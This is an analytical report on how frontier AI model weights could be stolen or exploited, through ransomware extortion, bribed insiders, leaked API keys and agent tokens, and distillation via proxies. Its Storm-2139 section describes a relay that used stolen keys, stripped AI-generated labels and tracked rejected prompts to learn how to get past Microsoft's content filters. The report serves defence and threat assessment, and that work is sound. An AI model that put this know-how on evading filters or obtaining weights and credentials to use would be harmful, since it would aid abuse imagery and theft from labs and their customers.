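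Criminals who have other options also need to do better than break even. For $1 million, a crew could make 225 ordinary attempts, with an expected income of $3.6 million on GuidePoint's figures or $11.1 million on Coveware's. Both are more than the $2.6 million from a successful theft of weights followed by extortion. The comparison slightly favors ordinary attacks, since 225 attempts would keep ten people busy for about 45 weeks and the crew might run out of good victims. On Chainalysis' figures, the ordinary attacks would lose money. But an affiliate who is good at extorting ordinary companies has little financial reason to try to steal weights without a buyer.

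### Four ways to profit from a stolen model

| Method | Who would pay | Can the buyer check the goods? | Can the thief keep a copy? | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | The lab | It can confirm the theft, but not the deletion | Yes | None |
| Resale | A rival company or other criminals | Yes, by running the model | Yes, and sell it again | Enough for the buyer to run the model |
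| Private use | Nobody, unless the thief sells the model's services | No buyer | Yes | Enough for the thief to run the model |
| Sale to a state | An intelligence service or a company working for it | Yes, with its own specialists | Yes | The state would probably have it already |

A lab facing extortion can easily find out whether the thief has its files by asking for a small part of them and comparing it with its own copy. It can't check whether the thief has deleted the files, which is what it would be paying for. Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, warns in the Veeam report that deletion usually "cannot be independently proven", and that evidence of deletion covers only one copy.

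A buyer of weights is in a better position because they can test whether the model works. Before paying, the buyer could ask to send questions to a running copy and compare the answers with those of the lab's public service. But a seller with no weights could secretly forward the questions to that service. The only convincing test is to run the files, but by then the buyer has them and may refuse to pay. Criminal forums handle this kind of problem by having a third party hold the money. For a sale of weights, the third party would have to be trustworthy with millions of dollars.

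The thief's ability to keep a copy matters more to some buyers than to others. A company seeking an advantage over its competitors would pay much less for a model the thief might sell to those competitors next week. A state that mainly wants the capability for itself may mind less, although it would lose some of the benefit if the lab learned of the theft from a second sale.

A syndicate could afford to rent the hardware needed to run the model. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 15 chips, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the two servers would cost about $35,000 a month. Storing each weight less precisely, in one byte, would halve the memory needed but might make the model slightly worse.

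Criminals could therefore use a stolen model privately, but this isn't obviously profitable. They can download many capable models for free, so a stolen one is worth only what it can do beyond those. They could also sell access to it, for example to people who want a model without the lab's restrictions. But serving many customers would take far more chips, and a public service would soon attract the attention of the lab and the police.

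A state would make the best customer, but it is less clear how a ransomware crew would find one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports Chainalysis's finding that criminals and state-linked spies now use some of the same hosting, proxy networks and malware. Sharing suppliers makes contact easier, but the two groups can rent the same servers without dealing with each other.

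A clearer example comes from outside the ransomware trade. In her interview with Pandagle, Johnson describes an employee who, after more than a decade at an American defence contractor, stole trade secrets about laser technology and arranged to sell them in China. He had legitimate access to the secrets and knew what they were worth. An affiliate who came across a lab's weights by accident might have neither legitimate access nor a sense of their value.

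### Selling the way in

Coveware expects criminals to look for ways to make money from network access other than direct extortion, because victims now pay less often. A ransomware crew doesn't need a market for weights if it can sell its access to someone who wants them. The buyer would then do the difficult work of reaching the weights. Selling access seems a more realistic route to stolen weights than a crew taking the model first and looking for a customer later.

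The crew would still compare the buyer's offer with what it could get from extortion. Once inside the lab's network, it would no longer have to discount its expected income for the risk of failing to get in. With a 20% chance of payment, a $22 million ransom and an 80% share, extorting the lab over its ordinary business data would be worth about $3.5 million. Brokers' usual rates would imply a price of $145,000 or less for a lab with $10 billion in revenue, which is far below that. A state could outbid the extortion, since RAND allows up to $10 million for a standard operation by a leading cyber power.

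A specialist broker or an employee with a password to sell might accept much less than $3.5 million, since both usually lack the tools or the wish to carry out extortion themselves. According to Computer Weekly's *Ransomware gangs focus on winning hearts and minds*, ransomware groups are already offering larger commissions to recruits, including insiders and security professionals.

The buyer would mainly worry that the crew would sell the access and then extort the lab anyway. The ransom note would alert the lab, which would look for the intruders and probably cut off the access before the buyer had found the weights. The buyer would have little reason to trust a promise not to do this, given how BlackCat reportedly treated its own affiliate. A careful buyer could instead pay in instalments for as long as the access kept working, which would give the crew a reason not to extort the lab.

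## Criminal offers to employees: the BBC reporter and Coinbase's support agents

Criminals who can't find a suitable login for sale can try to buy one from an employee. Most such offers stay secret, but details of three from 2025 became public. A BBC reporter turned one down, support agents for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase accepted another, and an employee of the security company CrowdStrike seems to have given the buyers only part of what they wanted.

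### Medusa's offer to Joe Tidy

In July 2025, a stranger called Syndicate messaged Joe Tidy, a BBC cyber correspondent, on the encrypted chat app Signal. Syndicate offered him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his work computer, and Tidy played along after taking advice from a senior editor, as he describes in *'You'll never need to work again'*.

Syndicate, who soon shortened the name to Syn, claimed to be the "reach out manager" of Medusa, a ransomware group that works through affiliates, as BlackCat did. American authorities had attributed more than 300 victims to Medusa by March 2025. Syn proposed that Tidy hand over his login details and security code so that the group could break into the BBC's systems and demand a ransom in bitcoin. Syn raised Tidy's share to 25% and talked of a ransom in the tens of millions, or 1% of the BBC's revenue.

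Tidy asked how he could trust a criminal to pay him. Syn offered to deposit 0.5 bitcoin, worth about $55,000 at the time, through a criminal forum, so that Tidy would get at least that much once he handed over his login. Syn also said insiders had helped with attacks on a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider. This may be true, but a recruiter would have good reason to make it up.

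The deposit may have been worth more than the share of the ransom. On Coveware's figures, one victim in five pays, and the payment is about $1 million, so a 25% share is worth about $51,000 on average, compared with $5 million if a victim paid a $20 million ransom. The chance that the break-in fails lowers the share's value further.

The offer was still generous for the trade. An affiliate usually keeps 80% of a ransom, so giving an insider 25% would use up nearly a third of the affiliate's share, whereas ordinary network access costs a few hundred dollars. Either Syn thought an insider's help was worth far more than the access brokers typically sell, or Syn didn't intend to pay.

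Syn then asked about the BBC's network and sent Tidy a command to run on his work laptop, to find out what internal access he had. After three days Tidy stalled, planning to consult the BBC's security staff. Syn set a deadline of midnight on Monday. Then Tidy's phone began receiving requests to approve a login to his BBC account, about one a minute. This is called MFA bombing, after multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The attacker keeps triggering requests in the hope that the victim will approve one by mistake or to make them stop. Hackers used MFA bombing to get into Uber in 2022.

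Tidy approved nothing and called the BBC's security team, which disconnected him from all BBC systems, including email. That evening Syn apologised, said the team had been testing the login page, and insisted that the deal was still open. After a few days without a reply, Syn deleted the Signal account. The BBC later restored Tidy's access with extra protections.

One careless tap would have given the criminals the access they had offered at least $55,000 for. Criminals can still target an employee who refuses a bribe, and by then they know who they are dealing with. Tidy didn't have the high-level access to the BBC's IT systems that Syn assumed he had, so the group would have started from a reporter's account and still had to find its way to anything valuable.

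### Coinbase's support agents

On May 11, 2025, an unknown sender emailed Coinbase, claimed to have data on its customers and demanded money to keep it private, according to a Coinbase regulatory filing (2025). The sender wanted $20 million. Coinbase announced in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that criminals had used "cash offers" to persuade a small group of overseas support agents to copy customer records. The company refused to pay and instead offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction.

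At least some of the agents worked for TaskUs, a Texas company that has supplied Coinbase with customer service staff since 2017. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, report that TaskUs identified two people who had illegally accessed Coinbase's data. In January 2025 TaskUs laid off 226 staff who worked for Coinbase at its centre in Indore, India. TaskUs believed that a much broader criminal campaign had recruited the two and had also affected other companies that provide services to Coinbase.

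The agents could see customers' names, addresses, phone numbers, account balances and transaction histories, as well as images of their identity documents. They couldn't see passwords or the private keys that control cryptocurrency, and they couldn't move customers' money, so the criminals contacted customers, pretended to be Coinbase, and persuaded them to transfer their cryptocurrency. Someone who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that one team bribed the agents and collected the data, while others carried out the scams, and that they agreed to split the proceeds. Two security researchers who had also spoken to this person found the claims credible.

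Reuters' *Coinbase breach linked to customer data leak in India, sources say* (2025) reports that TaskUs caught an employee photographing her work computer with her own phone, and that Coinbase knew about a leak there by January 2025. Coinbase says the data theft dates back to December 2024, but a lawsuit on behalf of customers, described by Fortune (2025), alleges that a TaskUs employee began stealing records in September 2024. If so, the theft went on for months before anyone stopped it.

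Coinbase did not say how large the bribes were. According to Weiss and Roberts' source, TaskUs workers in India earn $500 to $700 a month. The technology writer Molly White cites reports of less than $5,000 a year, which is under $420 a month. Sergio Garcia, who runs a cryptocurrency investigations company, told Weiss and Roberts that low wages make support agents more susceptible to bribes. Some criminals evidently agree, since ZeroFox saw one seeking partners to recruit insiders at large cryptocurrency exchanges, preferably people from "third-world" countries.

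The bribes were almost certainly tiny compared with the damage. The criminals took the data of more than 69,000 customers. Coinbase promised to reimburse those who had lost money to the scams and estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million, or about $2,600 to $5,800 per affected customer. Months later, Coinbase's chief executive announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former employee, but LexisNexis' *Coinbase CEO says ex-employee arrested in India* notes that he didn't explain in detail how the person was connected to a breach.

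### CrowdStrike's insider

In November 2025, the hacking collective Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted images of CrowdStrike's internal systems on Telegram. CrowdStrike then confirmed that it had dismissed an employee the month before for sharing pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that ShinyHunters, the group behind the Salesforce thefts, confirmed it had agreed to pay the insider $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network. The employee may never have received the money.

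CrowdStrike and the hackers disagree about what the hackers got. According to Hackread's *CrowdStrike Fires Worker Over Insider Leak to Scattered Lapsus Hunters*, the hackers claimed to have received authentication cookies, a kind of session token. Information Age's *CrowdStrike fires insider for working with hackers* reports that they also claimed to have entered through Gainsight, one of CrowdStrike's suppliers, and that CrowdStrike called this claim "false". CrowdStrike maintains that nobody compromised its systems, and it reported no exposure of customer data, according to Paganini (2025) in *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*.

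The insider most likely supplied screenshots, and perhaps some tokens that didn't work or that CrowdStrike cancelled in time. Neither side's account is fully reliable, since hackers like to exaggerate and a security company has a lot to lose by admitting to a break-in. But the hackers published screenshots, and a group that likes publicity would probably have published more impressive material if it had any.

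The $25,000 price is informative even if nobody paid it, because it is about 37 times the average asking price for network access in 2025. Brokers mostly sell whatever access they happen to have, whereas ShinyHunters wanted access to a particular company whose software protects many others.

Insiders in both the Coinbase and CrowdStrike cases photographed their screens, which gets around any limit on downloads. This method would work well for stealing source code, a description of a training technique, or a diagram showing where a lab stores its weights, but not for the weights themselves. If one photograph captured 2,500 bytes, copying a two-terabyte model would take 800 million photographs, or about 25 years at one per second.

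### Brokers, escrow and prices

TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, an August 2026 study, describes an organised trade in employees' help. Brokers connect criminals with willing employees, recruiters offer bonuses for referrals, and escrow services hold the buyer's money until the insider delivers. The researchers watched criminal forums and messaging channels for two years and combined the advertisements they found with documented crimes.

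The study finds that criminals value employees' authority to approve things more than their access to a system. A phone company employee, for example, can move a customer's number to a criminal's SIM card, letting the criminal receive the customer's login codes. A delivery company employee can release a payment to a fraudster by marking a parcel as delivered. The equivalent at a frontier lab would be someone who can approve access to the weights or a large data transfer, not necessarily a senior researcher.

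Insiders also sell lasting access to whole systems. ITPro's *'The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore'* reports prices from the study ranging from a few hundred dollars for logins to a government-linked platform up to much higher sums for administrator control inside large companies. The security company Check Point found many advertisements offering $3,000 to $15,000 for one-time access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Insiders Become Prime Targets for Cybercriminals*. Even $3,000 would be at least four months' wages for a TaskUs agent earning $500 to $700 a month.

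| Form of payment | Example | When the insider gets paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per action | $1,000 to $7,000 to lift a ban on a social media account | After each action | ITPro |
| Daily rate | $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information | For as long as the work continues | ITPro |
| Fee for access | $3,000 to $15,000 | Once the access changes hands | eSecurity Planet |
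| Share of a ransom | 15%, then 25%, from Medusa | Only if the victim pays, apart from any deposit | Tidy |

A criminal who offers a fixed fee takes the risk that the scheme will fail. Offering a share instead shifts most of that risk to the insider, who also has to trust the criminal to report the proceeds honestly. A recruiter can therefore promise a very large share at little cost. ZeroFox's *The Malicious Insider Threat* (2026) mentions an offer of 40% of a presumed $2.5 million ransom, or $1 million. Medusa's deposit combined the two, guaranteeing a minimum while the rest depended on the ransom.

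A share of the proceeds would be a poor way to pay an insider for help with stealing weights. A state might never earn any money from the model, and the insider couldn't check how much a private buyer had made from it. A fixed sum seems more likely, perhaps paid in stages. Criminals who recruit insiders already use staged payments and escrow, according to a study by the security company Intel 471 reported in *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026).

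TrendAI, the part of Trend Micro that serves business customers, gains if companies worry about insiders. Its description of the trade is still believable, because Intel 471 independently found brokers, referral fees and shared revenue. But Intel 471 also sells security services, and neither company can say how many of the advertised deals went through. The prices are what people asked or offered, like those in brokers' listings.

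TrendAI also predicts that the AI sector will be "the next high-value target", and gives model weights as one reason. Its overview of the findings covers ten areas of the economy, including social media, retail and petrol stations, but not AI companies. The closest thing to an observed threat may come from Intel 471's *Recruit, Dupe and Coerce*, which reports that criminals have tried to recruit insiders at major cloud providers. Frontier labs run many of their models on rented cloud machines, so a few employees at these providers may have access that could help someone steal weights, though most probably don't.

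### How many offers there are

Counts of insider advertisements vary widely depending on whether analysts include duplicates. The security company Flashpoint found 9,731 insider-related posts in October 2026, but only 927 after removing duplicates (*Insider Threat Report*, 2026). Some posts were general discussion, and Flashpoint, which sells monitoring of criminal channels, could not verify whether the offers were genuine.

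Intel 471's sample was much smaller, at 85 records. Pogorelec reports that 45 were recruitment attempts, 15 came from people claiming to have insider capabilities, and 12 advertised services that relied on insiders. Flashpoint's data for July 2026 suggest the opposite balance, with 75% of posts coming from insiders selling access, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?*. The companies watch different channels and sort posts differently, so neither result settles whether recruiters or insiders usually initiate contact. If many insiders advertise themselves, a company can't rely on staff to report suspicious approaches, because those insiders can sell access without being approached.

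Of Flashpoint's 927 unique posts, 69 concerned technology companies, as did 17 of the leads in Intel 471's sample. Neither count separates AI companies from other technology companies. Most of the demand in both datasets was for help with fraud, such as fake refunds, diverted parcels and hijacked phone numbers, and criminals seeking that help would have little use for a researcher at an AI lab.

### The Cifas survey

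In a 2026 British survey by Cifas, a non-profit fraud prevention service, 13% of respondents had either sold their login details to a former colleague in the past 12 months or knew someone who had. The sample was 2,000 British employees of companies with at least 1,000 staff. Cifas' *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* and Infosecurity Magazine's *One in Eight Workers Has Sold Their Corporate Logins* both have headlines that wrongly describe the whole 13% as sellers, though the Infosecurity article describes the result correctly further down.

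The true share of sellers could be far below 13%, because the question included the words "or someone you know", according to Heaton's *Insider fraud is mostly the people you already hired*. As an illustration, suppose that each respondent would know if any of 20 colleagues had sold a login, and that sellers are spread evenly. Then 13% of respondents would answer yes if only about 0.7% of employees had sold one. With five such colleagues instead of 20, the share would be about 2.3%.

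The buyer in the question was also a former colleague, who might want old files or the use of a paid subscription. Selling a login to someone familiar is still dangerous, but an employee who would do that wouldn't necessarily sell one to a ransomware group.

Cifas also asked whether selling access was justifiable, and 13% of respondents said it was. The share was 43% among top executives and 81% among business owners. A sample of employees at large companies can't include many business owners, so the 81% may come from a handful of people, some of whom may have misread the question. Cifas sells training and other services against insider fraud, and its press release recommends training. The survey is decent evidence that some employees sell logins, but it doesn't reliably show how many do.

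Even a rate of 0.7% could matter, since it would mean about 20 sellers at a company with 3,000 employees. Most of them would probably have no access to anything as sensitive as weights.

### Who accepted, and what they could reach

| Case | Person's role | Offer | Person's access | What the outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Reporter | 15%, then 25% of a ransom, with a $55,000 deposit | Ordinary staff systems | Nothing |
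| Coinbase | Customer support agents | Cash, in amounts Coinbase didn't disclose | Customer records | Data on more than 69,000 customers |
| CrowdStrike | Employee, role not made public | $25,000, according to the hackers | Internal dashboards | Screenshots, and also session tokens if the hackers are right |

In the two successful approaches, the outsiders reached a company's business information. The insiders' part was easy, since a person can photograph a screen alone and in seconds. Copying weights would be much harder, so an outsider might ask a lab employee for something smaller, such as a login or a description of the lab's defenses, and do the rest without the employee.

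Low pay probably made Coinbase's support agents easier to bribe, but these cases aren't enough to tell how much pay matters. Tidy received the largest offer and turned it down, but as a journalist who covers cybercrime, he was a very poor target for Syn. Better-paid people accept bribes too, including the ransomware negotiator Angelo Martino. Tidy also mentions an IT worker in Brazil who was arrested for selling his login to hackers. Police say the sale led to a $100 million loss for a bank. Engineers at frontier labs may demand larger bribes than support agents do, but a buyer seeking model weights might also have more to spend.

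Nobody knows how often such offers succeed, because employees who ignore a stranger's message have little reason to tell anyone, and those who accept have good reason to keep quiet. Syn told Tidy that Tidy would be surprised how many employees cooperate, but Syn was trying to recruit him at the time.

The successes that become public are also unusual. Coinbase disclosed the bribery after an extortion demand, and CrowdStrike confirmed its case after hackers posted the screenshots. A state that bribed someone to help it copy a model would avoid making demands or posting evidence, so the public cases probably underrepresent the kind of buyer that matters most for weights.

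An outsider's chance of recruiting an insider depends on how often employees report offers as well as how often they accept them. Suppose an outsider approaches one employee after another until someone either accepts or reports the offer. If 1% of employees would accept and 10% would report it, the outsider has about a 9% chance of recruiting someone before the company finds out. If only 1% would report it, the chance is 50%. No public data exist on either rate at frontier labs.

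## Stolen API keys and agent tokens: Storm-2139 and Salesloft Drift

Criminals don't always need an employee's help, because developers often leave working keys where anyone can copy them. Programs use keys and tokens to show whom they are acting for, and anyone with a copy can do whatever the original program could. The kind of credential determines how close a thief can get to a model's weights.

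### What each kind of credential opens

A model API key gives its holder little beyond the use of the model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service, and Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen keys, explains how the keys work. Each is a random string of 52 letters and digits, which a customer's software sends along with every request. The service has three sets of functions:

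- inference, which takes a prompt and returns text or an image;
- authoring, which lets a customer upload files and fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data;
- the control plane, for management tasks such as setting up a model for the customer's use.

API keys are meant for the first two. The model stays on Microsoft's machines, and none of these functions sends its weights to the customer. A thief with a key can run up the customer's bill and may be able to interfere with files the customer has uploaded, but can't read the weights.

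Cloud credentials can be far more dangerous, because a cloud account may contain stored files, databases and running machines. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attacks driven by AI agents with stolen service principals, the identities that programs use in Microsoft's cloud. The attackers explored victims' accounts, deleted resources and looked for more credentials. If a lab kept weights in cloud storage, a thief whose credential allowed read access to that storage could download them just as the lab's own software does.

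| Credential | What a thief can do with it | Could it lead to the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Send requests at the owner's expense | No, it returns only the model's answers |
| Token for a business app | Read or export the records the app can reach | Only if those records contain other credentials |
| Code repository token | Copy private code, and sometimes change it | Indirectly, through keys in the code or tampering with software the lab runs |
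| Cloud identity | Anything its permissions allow | Yes, if it can read the right storage or control the right machines |
| Storage key | Download the files in that storage | Yes, if the weights are there |

### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using stolen customer API keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft calls the network responsible Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and payment, and users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

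A user typed a description of an image into a simple app. The app sent it to a relay server run by the group, which forwarded it to Microsoft with a stolen key. The image came back through the same relay, which could also remove the hidden label marking it as AI-generated. The app reported which descriptions Microsoft's filters had rejected, which helped the group learn how to get around the filters. Users did not need their own key or any technical skill.

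Microsoft gives two slightly different accounts of how the group got the keys. In its announcement, it says members collected exposed credentials from public sources. In its complaint, filed the same day, it says the precise method is unknown for at least some of the keys and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that traded in breached data. The group may well have found some keys in public code and got others from criminals.

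Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and unsealed the case in January 2025. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that Microsoft named four alleged members in February: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft accuses the group of breaking computer fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws. These are allegations in a civil case, not court findings. Microsoft withheld the names of two people in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The Record reports that Microsoft was preparing to refer suspects to police in the US and abroad.

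The seizure turned group members against each other. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users and suggested the scheme might be stealing millions from Azure. Its anonymous author was trying to get other people into trouble, so these numbers aren't reliable.

The lawsuit disrupted this group but could do much less about the trade as a whole. All four named defendants appear to live outside the United States, where an American civil judgment is hard to enforce. Several members also had their own versions of the relay software, some in online code repositories, so taking down one website left copies elsewhere.

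Microsoft alleges that the group used the stolen keys to make thousands of harmful images. The keys did not let the group copy the image model itself. Three of the users Microsoft later identified apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, so some people may have used the service only to get free or cheap access to a good model.

### The price of resold access

Criminals now sell such access more openly. Stealing paid access to language models is commonly called "LLMjacking", the term Google uses in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). According to David's summary of Google's figures in *LLMjacking* (2026), some victims received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some lost $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. Google believes that a service called Jet Night, which offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, runs on stolen keys.

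At that price, a bill of $100,000 equals a month's fees from about 1,670 subscribers. An honest reseller would go bankrupt if many of its customers used the service heavily, but one using stolen keys leaves the victims with the bill. Google's figures are for bad cases, and a typical victim may lose much less.

Some of these thieves hold more access than they need. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that they steal cloud credentials as well as API keys to get at models. A thief who wants only free use of a model might never look at the files a cloud credential gives access to, but might sell the credential to someone who would.

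*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes how criminals find the AI systems they exploit. The security company Pillar set up decoy AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The attackers looked for systems left open to the internet, tested whether they could use them, and sold the access through a marketplace. A single automated scanner can produce thousands of sessions, so the session count doesn't show how many criminals took part.

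Attackers can also use one company's stolen AI keys to search for weaknesses at another, at the first company's expense. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen AI keys and is sold on criminal forums.

### Keys in public code

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials, counted 28.65 million new secrets in code that developers made public on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than a year earlier. About 1.28 million were for AI services, an increase of 81%.

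Part of that increase may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. The total also includes keys for search and workflow tools that developers use alongside models. About 113,000 of the secrets were keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, so a thief who steals one gains free computing but no access to a secret model.

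Leaked keys can work for years. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. A heading in GitGuardian's report overstates this result by applying the 64% to all secrets leaked in 2022, though the test covered only those confirmed as valid. An owner who hasn't cancelled a leaked key after four years probably doesn't know about the leak, or doesn't know what would stop working without the key.

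### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers. Many companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one app act inside another without knowing the user's password. Drift held a token for each connection, so anyone who stole them could enter many companies' accounts.

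*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker whom Google calls UNC6395 stole data from companies' Salesforce instances from about August 8 to at least August 18, 2025. The criminals in the ShinyHunters campaign had to trick each company into connecting a malicious app, whereas UNC6395 got in with the tokens of a legitimate app, Drift, that its customers had connected themselves. A second factor at login would not have helped, because the tokens came from connections that the customers had already approved.

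Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also puts the number in the hundreds. Google's 700 may include organisations that lost nothing.

The attacker exported records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud, and tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data. Google believes the main aim was to find more credentials. People who need urgent help sometimes paste a password or key into a support case. GitGuardian found that about 28% of the leaks it tracks begin outside code, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira.

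This search makes the case relevant to model weights. Drift's tokens opened only business systems, but a working cloud key among the stolen records could have given the attacker access to a customer's stored files. If an engineer at a frontier lab had pasted a storage key with broad access into a support case, the theft of a sales chatbot's token could have led to a theft of weights. That would have been an unusual mistake, and the lab's other defenses might still have stopped the download.

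On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, 12 days after the attacker's first known activity. Google reported on August 28 that the attacker had also used tokens for the Drift Email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

Revoking the tokens cut off the attacker's access to every customer's Salesforce account at once. The secrets in the stolen records were harder to deal with because each customer had to find and replace its own. The attacker had deleted the jobs that ran the searches in Salesforce, but the logs remained, so customers could still check what the attacker could have taken.

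### Why agents widen the exposure

Drift mostly handled chats and sales records. By 2026, many companies also had agents that wrote code, read documents and operated cloud machines. Each of these needs agent credentials, the keys or tokens that let it act in other systems. An agent often works when nobody is there to type a password or approve a login, and the simplest way to allow this is to issue a long-lived token.

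Of the issues GitGuardian flagged for customers who use its software to manage machine credentials, 60.4% involved secrets still in use well after they were due to be replaced. That figure is a share of the flagged issues, so it doesn't mean that most credentials are too old. A token that expired within an hour would be worth much less to a thief who couldn't renew it.

Users also tend to give agents broad permissions so that the agents can handle many kinds of task. GitGuardian reports, for example, that tokens for Coze, a platform for building agents, often cover a whole account. In January 2026, an agent called OpenClaw became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Days later, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in OpenClaw users' public workspaces. One exposed all of a healthcare company's corporate documentation. Another gave full control of a financial technology startup's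 cluster, the group of machines that runs its software.

Neither of these was a frontier lab. But a thief with a credential like the startup's for a cluster running a frontier model could control machines that have the weights in memory. That credential would be far more valuable than a model API key, even though a developer might leave either one in the same file.

In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through free software packages and collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these computers and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the output of earlier programs. Deleting one copy leaves the others usable, so the owner has to cancel the secret itself. About 59% of the machines were automated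 systems that teams share for building and testing software, rather than personal computers.

Official instructions sometimes encourage the copying. Many agents connect to tools and data through a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files and notes that popular setup guides often tell developers to put keys directly into these files. Only 2,117 of the secrets (8.8%) were confirmed to work.

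An AI gateway passes a company's requests to several model providers and usually needs a key for each, so one break-in can yield all the keys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who broke into AI gateways, including ones that run LiteLLM, and collected credentials from them.

Responsibility for an agent's credentials is often unclear. An employee may set up an agent, connect it to five services and then change jobs, while the agent keeps using the same tokens. GitGuardian advises companies to find out which machine identities they have, who owns each one and what it can access. A security team without this information may hesitate to revoke a leaked token because doing so might break something important.

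Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used a hacking framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that apps use to identify themselves through OAuth. Agents then used these secrets to act inside the victims' systems. As in the Drift theft, an app's credentials gave attackers access to an organisation's systems, but these attackers could start from public code without breaking into a supplier. Automation probably leaves owners less time to cancel a secret after it leaks.

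### Distillation through proxies and shared accounts

A developer needs many of a model's answers to distill it, but American AI companies limit access from China, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. A stolen key can get around these restrictions because the requests seem to come from an established customer in a permitted country. An account opened under a false identity can do the same, though someone has to pay for it.

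A reseller can spread one buyer's requests over many keys or accounts so that no single one looks suspicious. It could also collect training data from its other customers. Storm-2139's relay logged prompts and saved images before passing them on. A similar relay for text could store every question and answer and sell the collection to a company that never sent a request itself.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say they have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The targets include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

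The agencies' summary lists several routes to the models:

- the labs' own APIs and cloud providers;
- aggregators, which offer many companies' models and hide details about the user;
- proxies known as transfer stations, which get around regional restrictions;
- premium subscriptions, bought in bulk and shared among developers.

None of these requires a stolen key. A transfer station could use stolen keys without telling its customers, but the summary accuses the six companies of getting around restrictions and breaking terms of use, not of stealing credentials.

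Large companies also have little financial need for stolen keys. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $150,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models. Such a company would use a proxy mainly for access and anonymity, although the agencies say that sharing subscriptions also saves money.

Distillation is hard to catch by looking for large transfers. At about four bytes per token, 10 billion tokens take up 40 gigabytes, or 2% of the size of a two-terabyte model, spread across millions of separate answers. The agencies advise labs to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

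Some details in the advisory don't fit together. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models using American models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

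### How much distillation helps

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique in AI research, but they call the six companies' use of it malicious. They also describe it as the "critical core" of the companies' model development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

Scale alone is weak evidence for that. DeepSeek's technical report says the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 10 billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. But a small share can have a large effect, because companies tend to use a stronger model's answers late in training, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason through a problem or use tools. Training the same model with and without the distilled data would be a much better test, but only the companies could easily do it.

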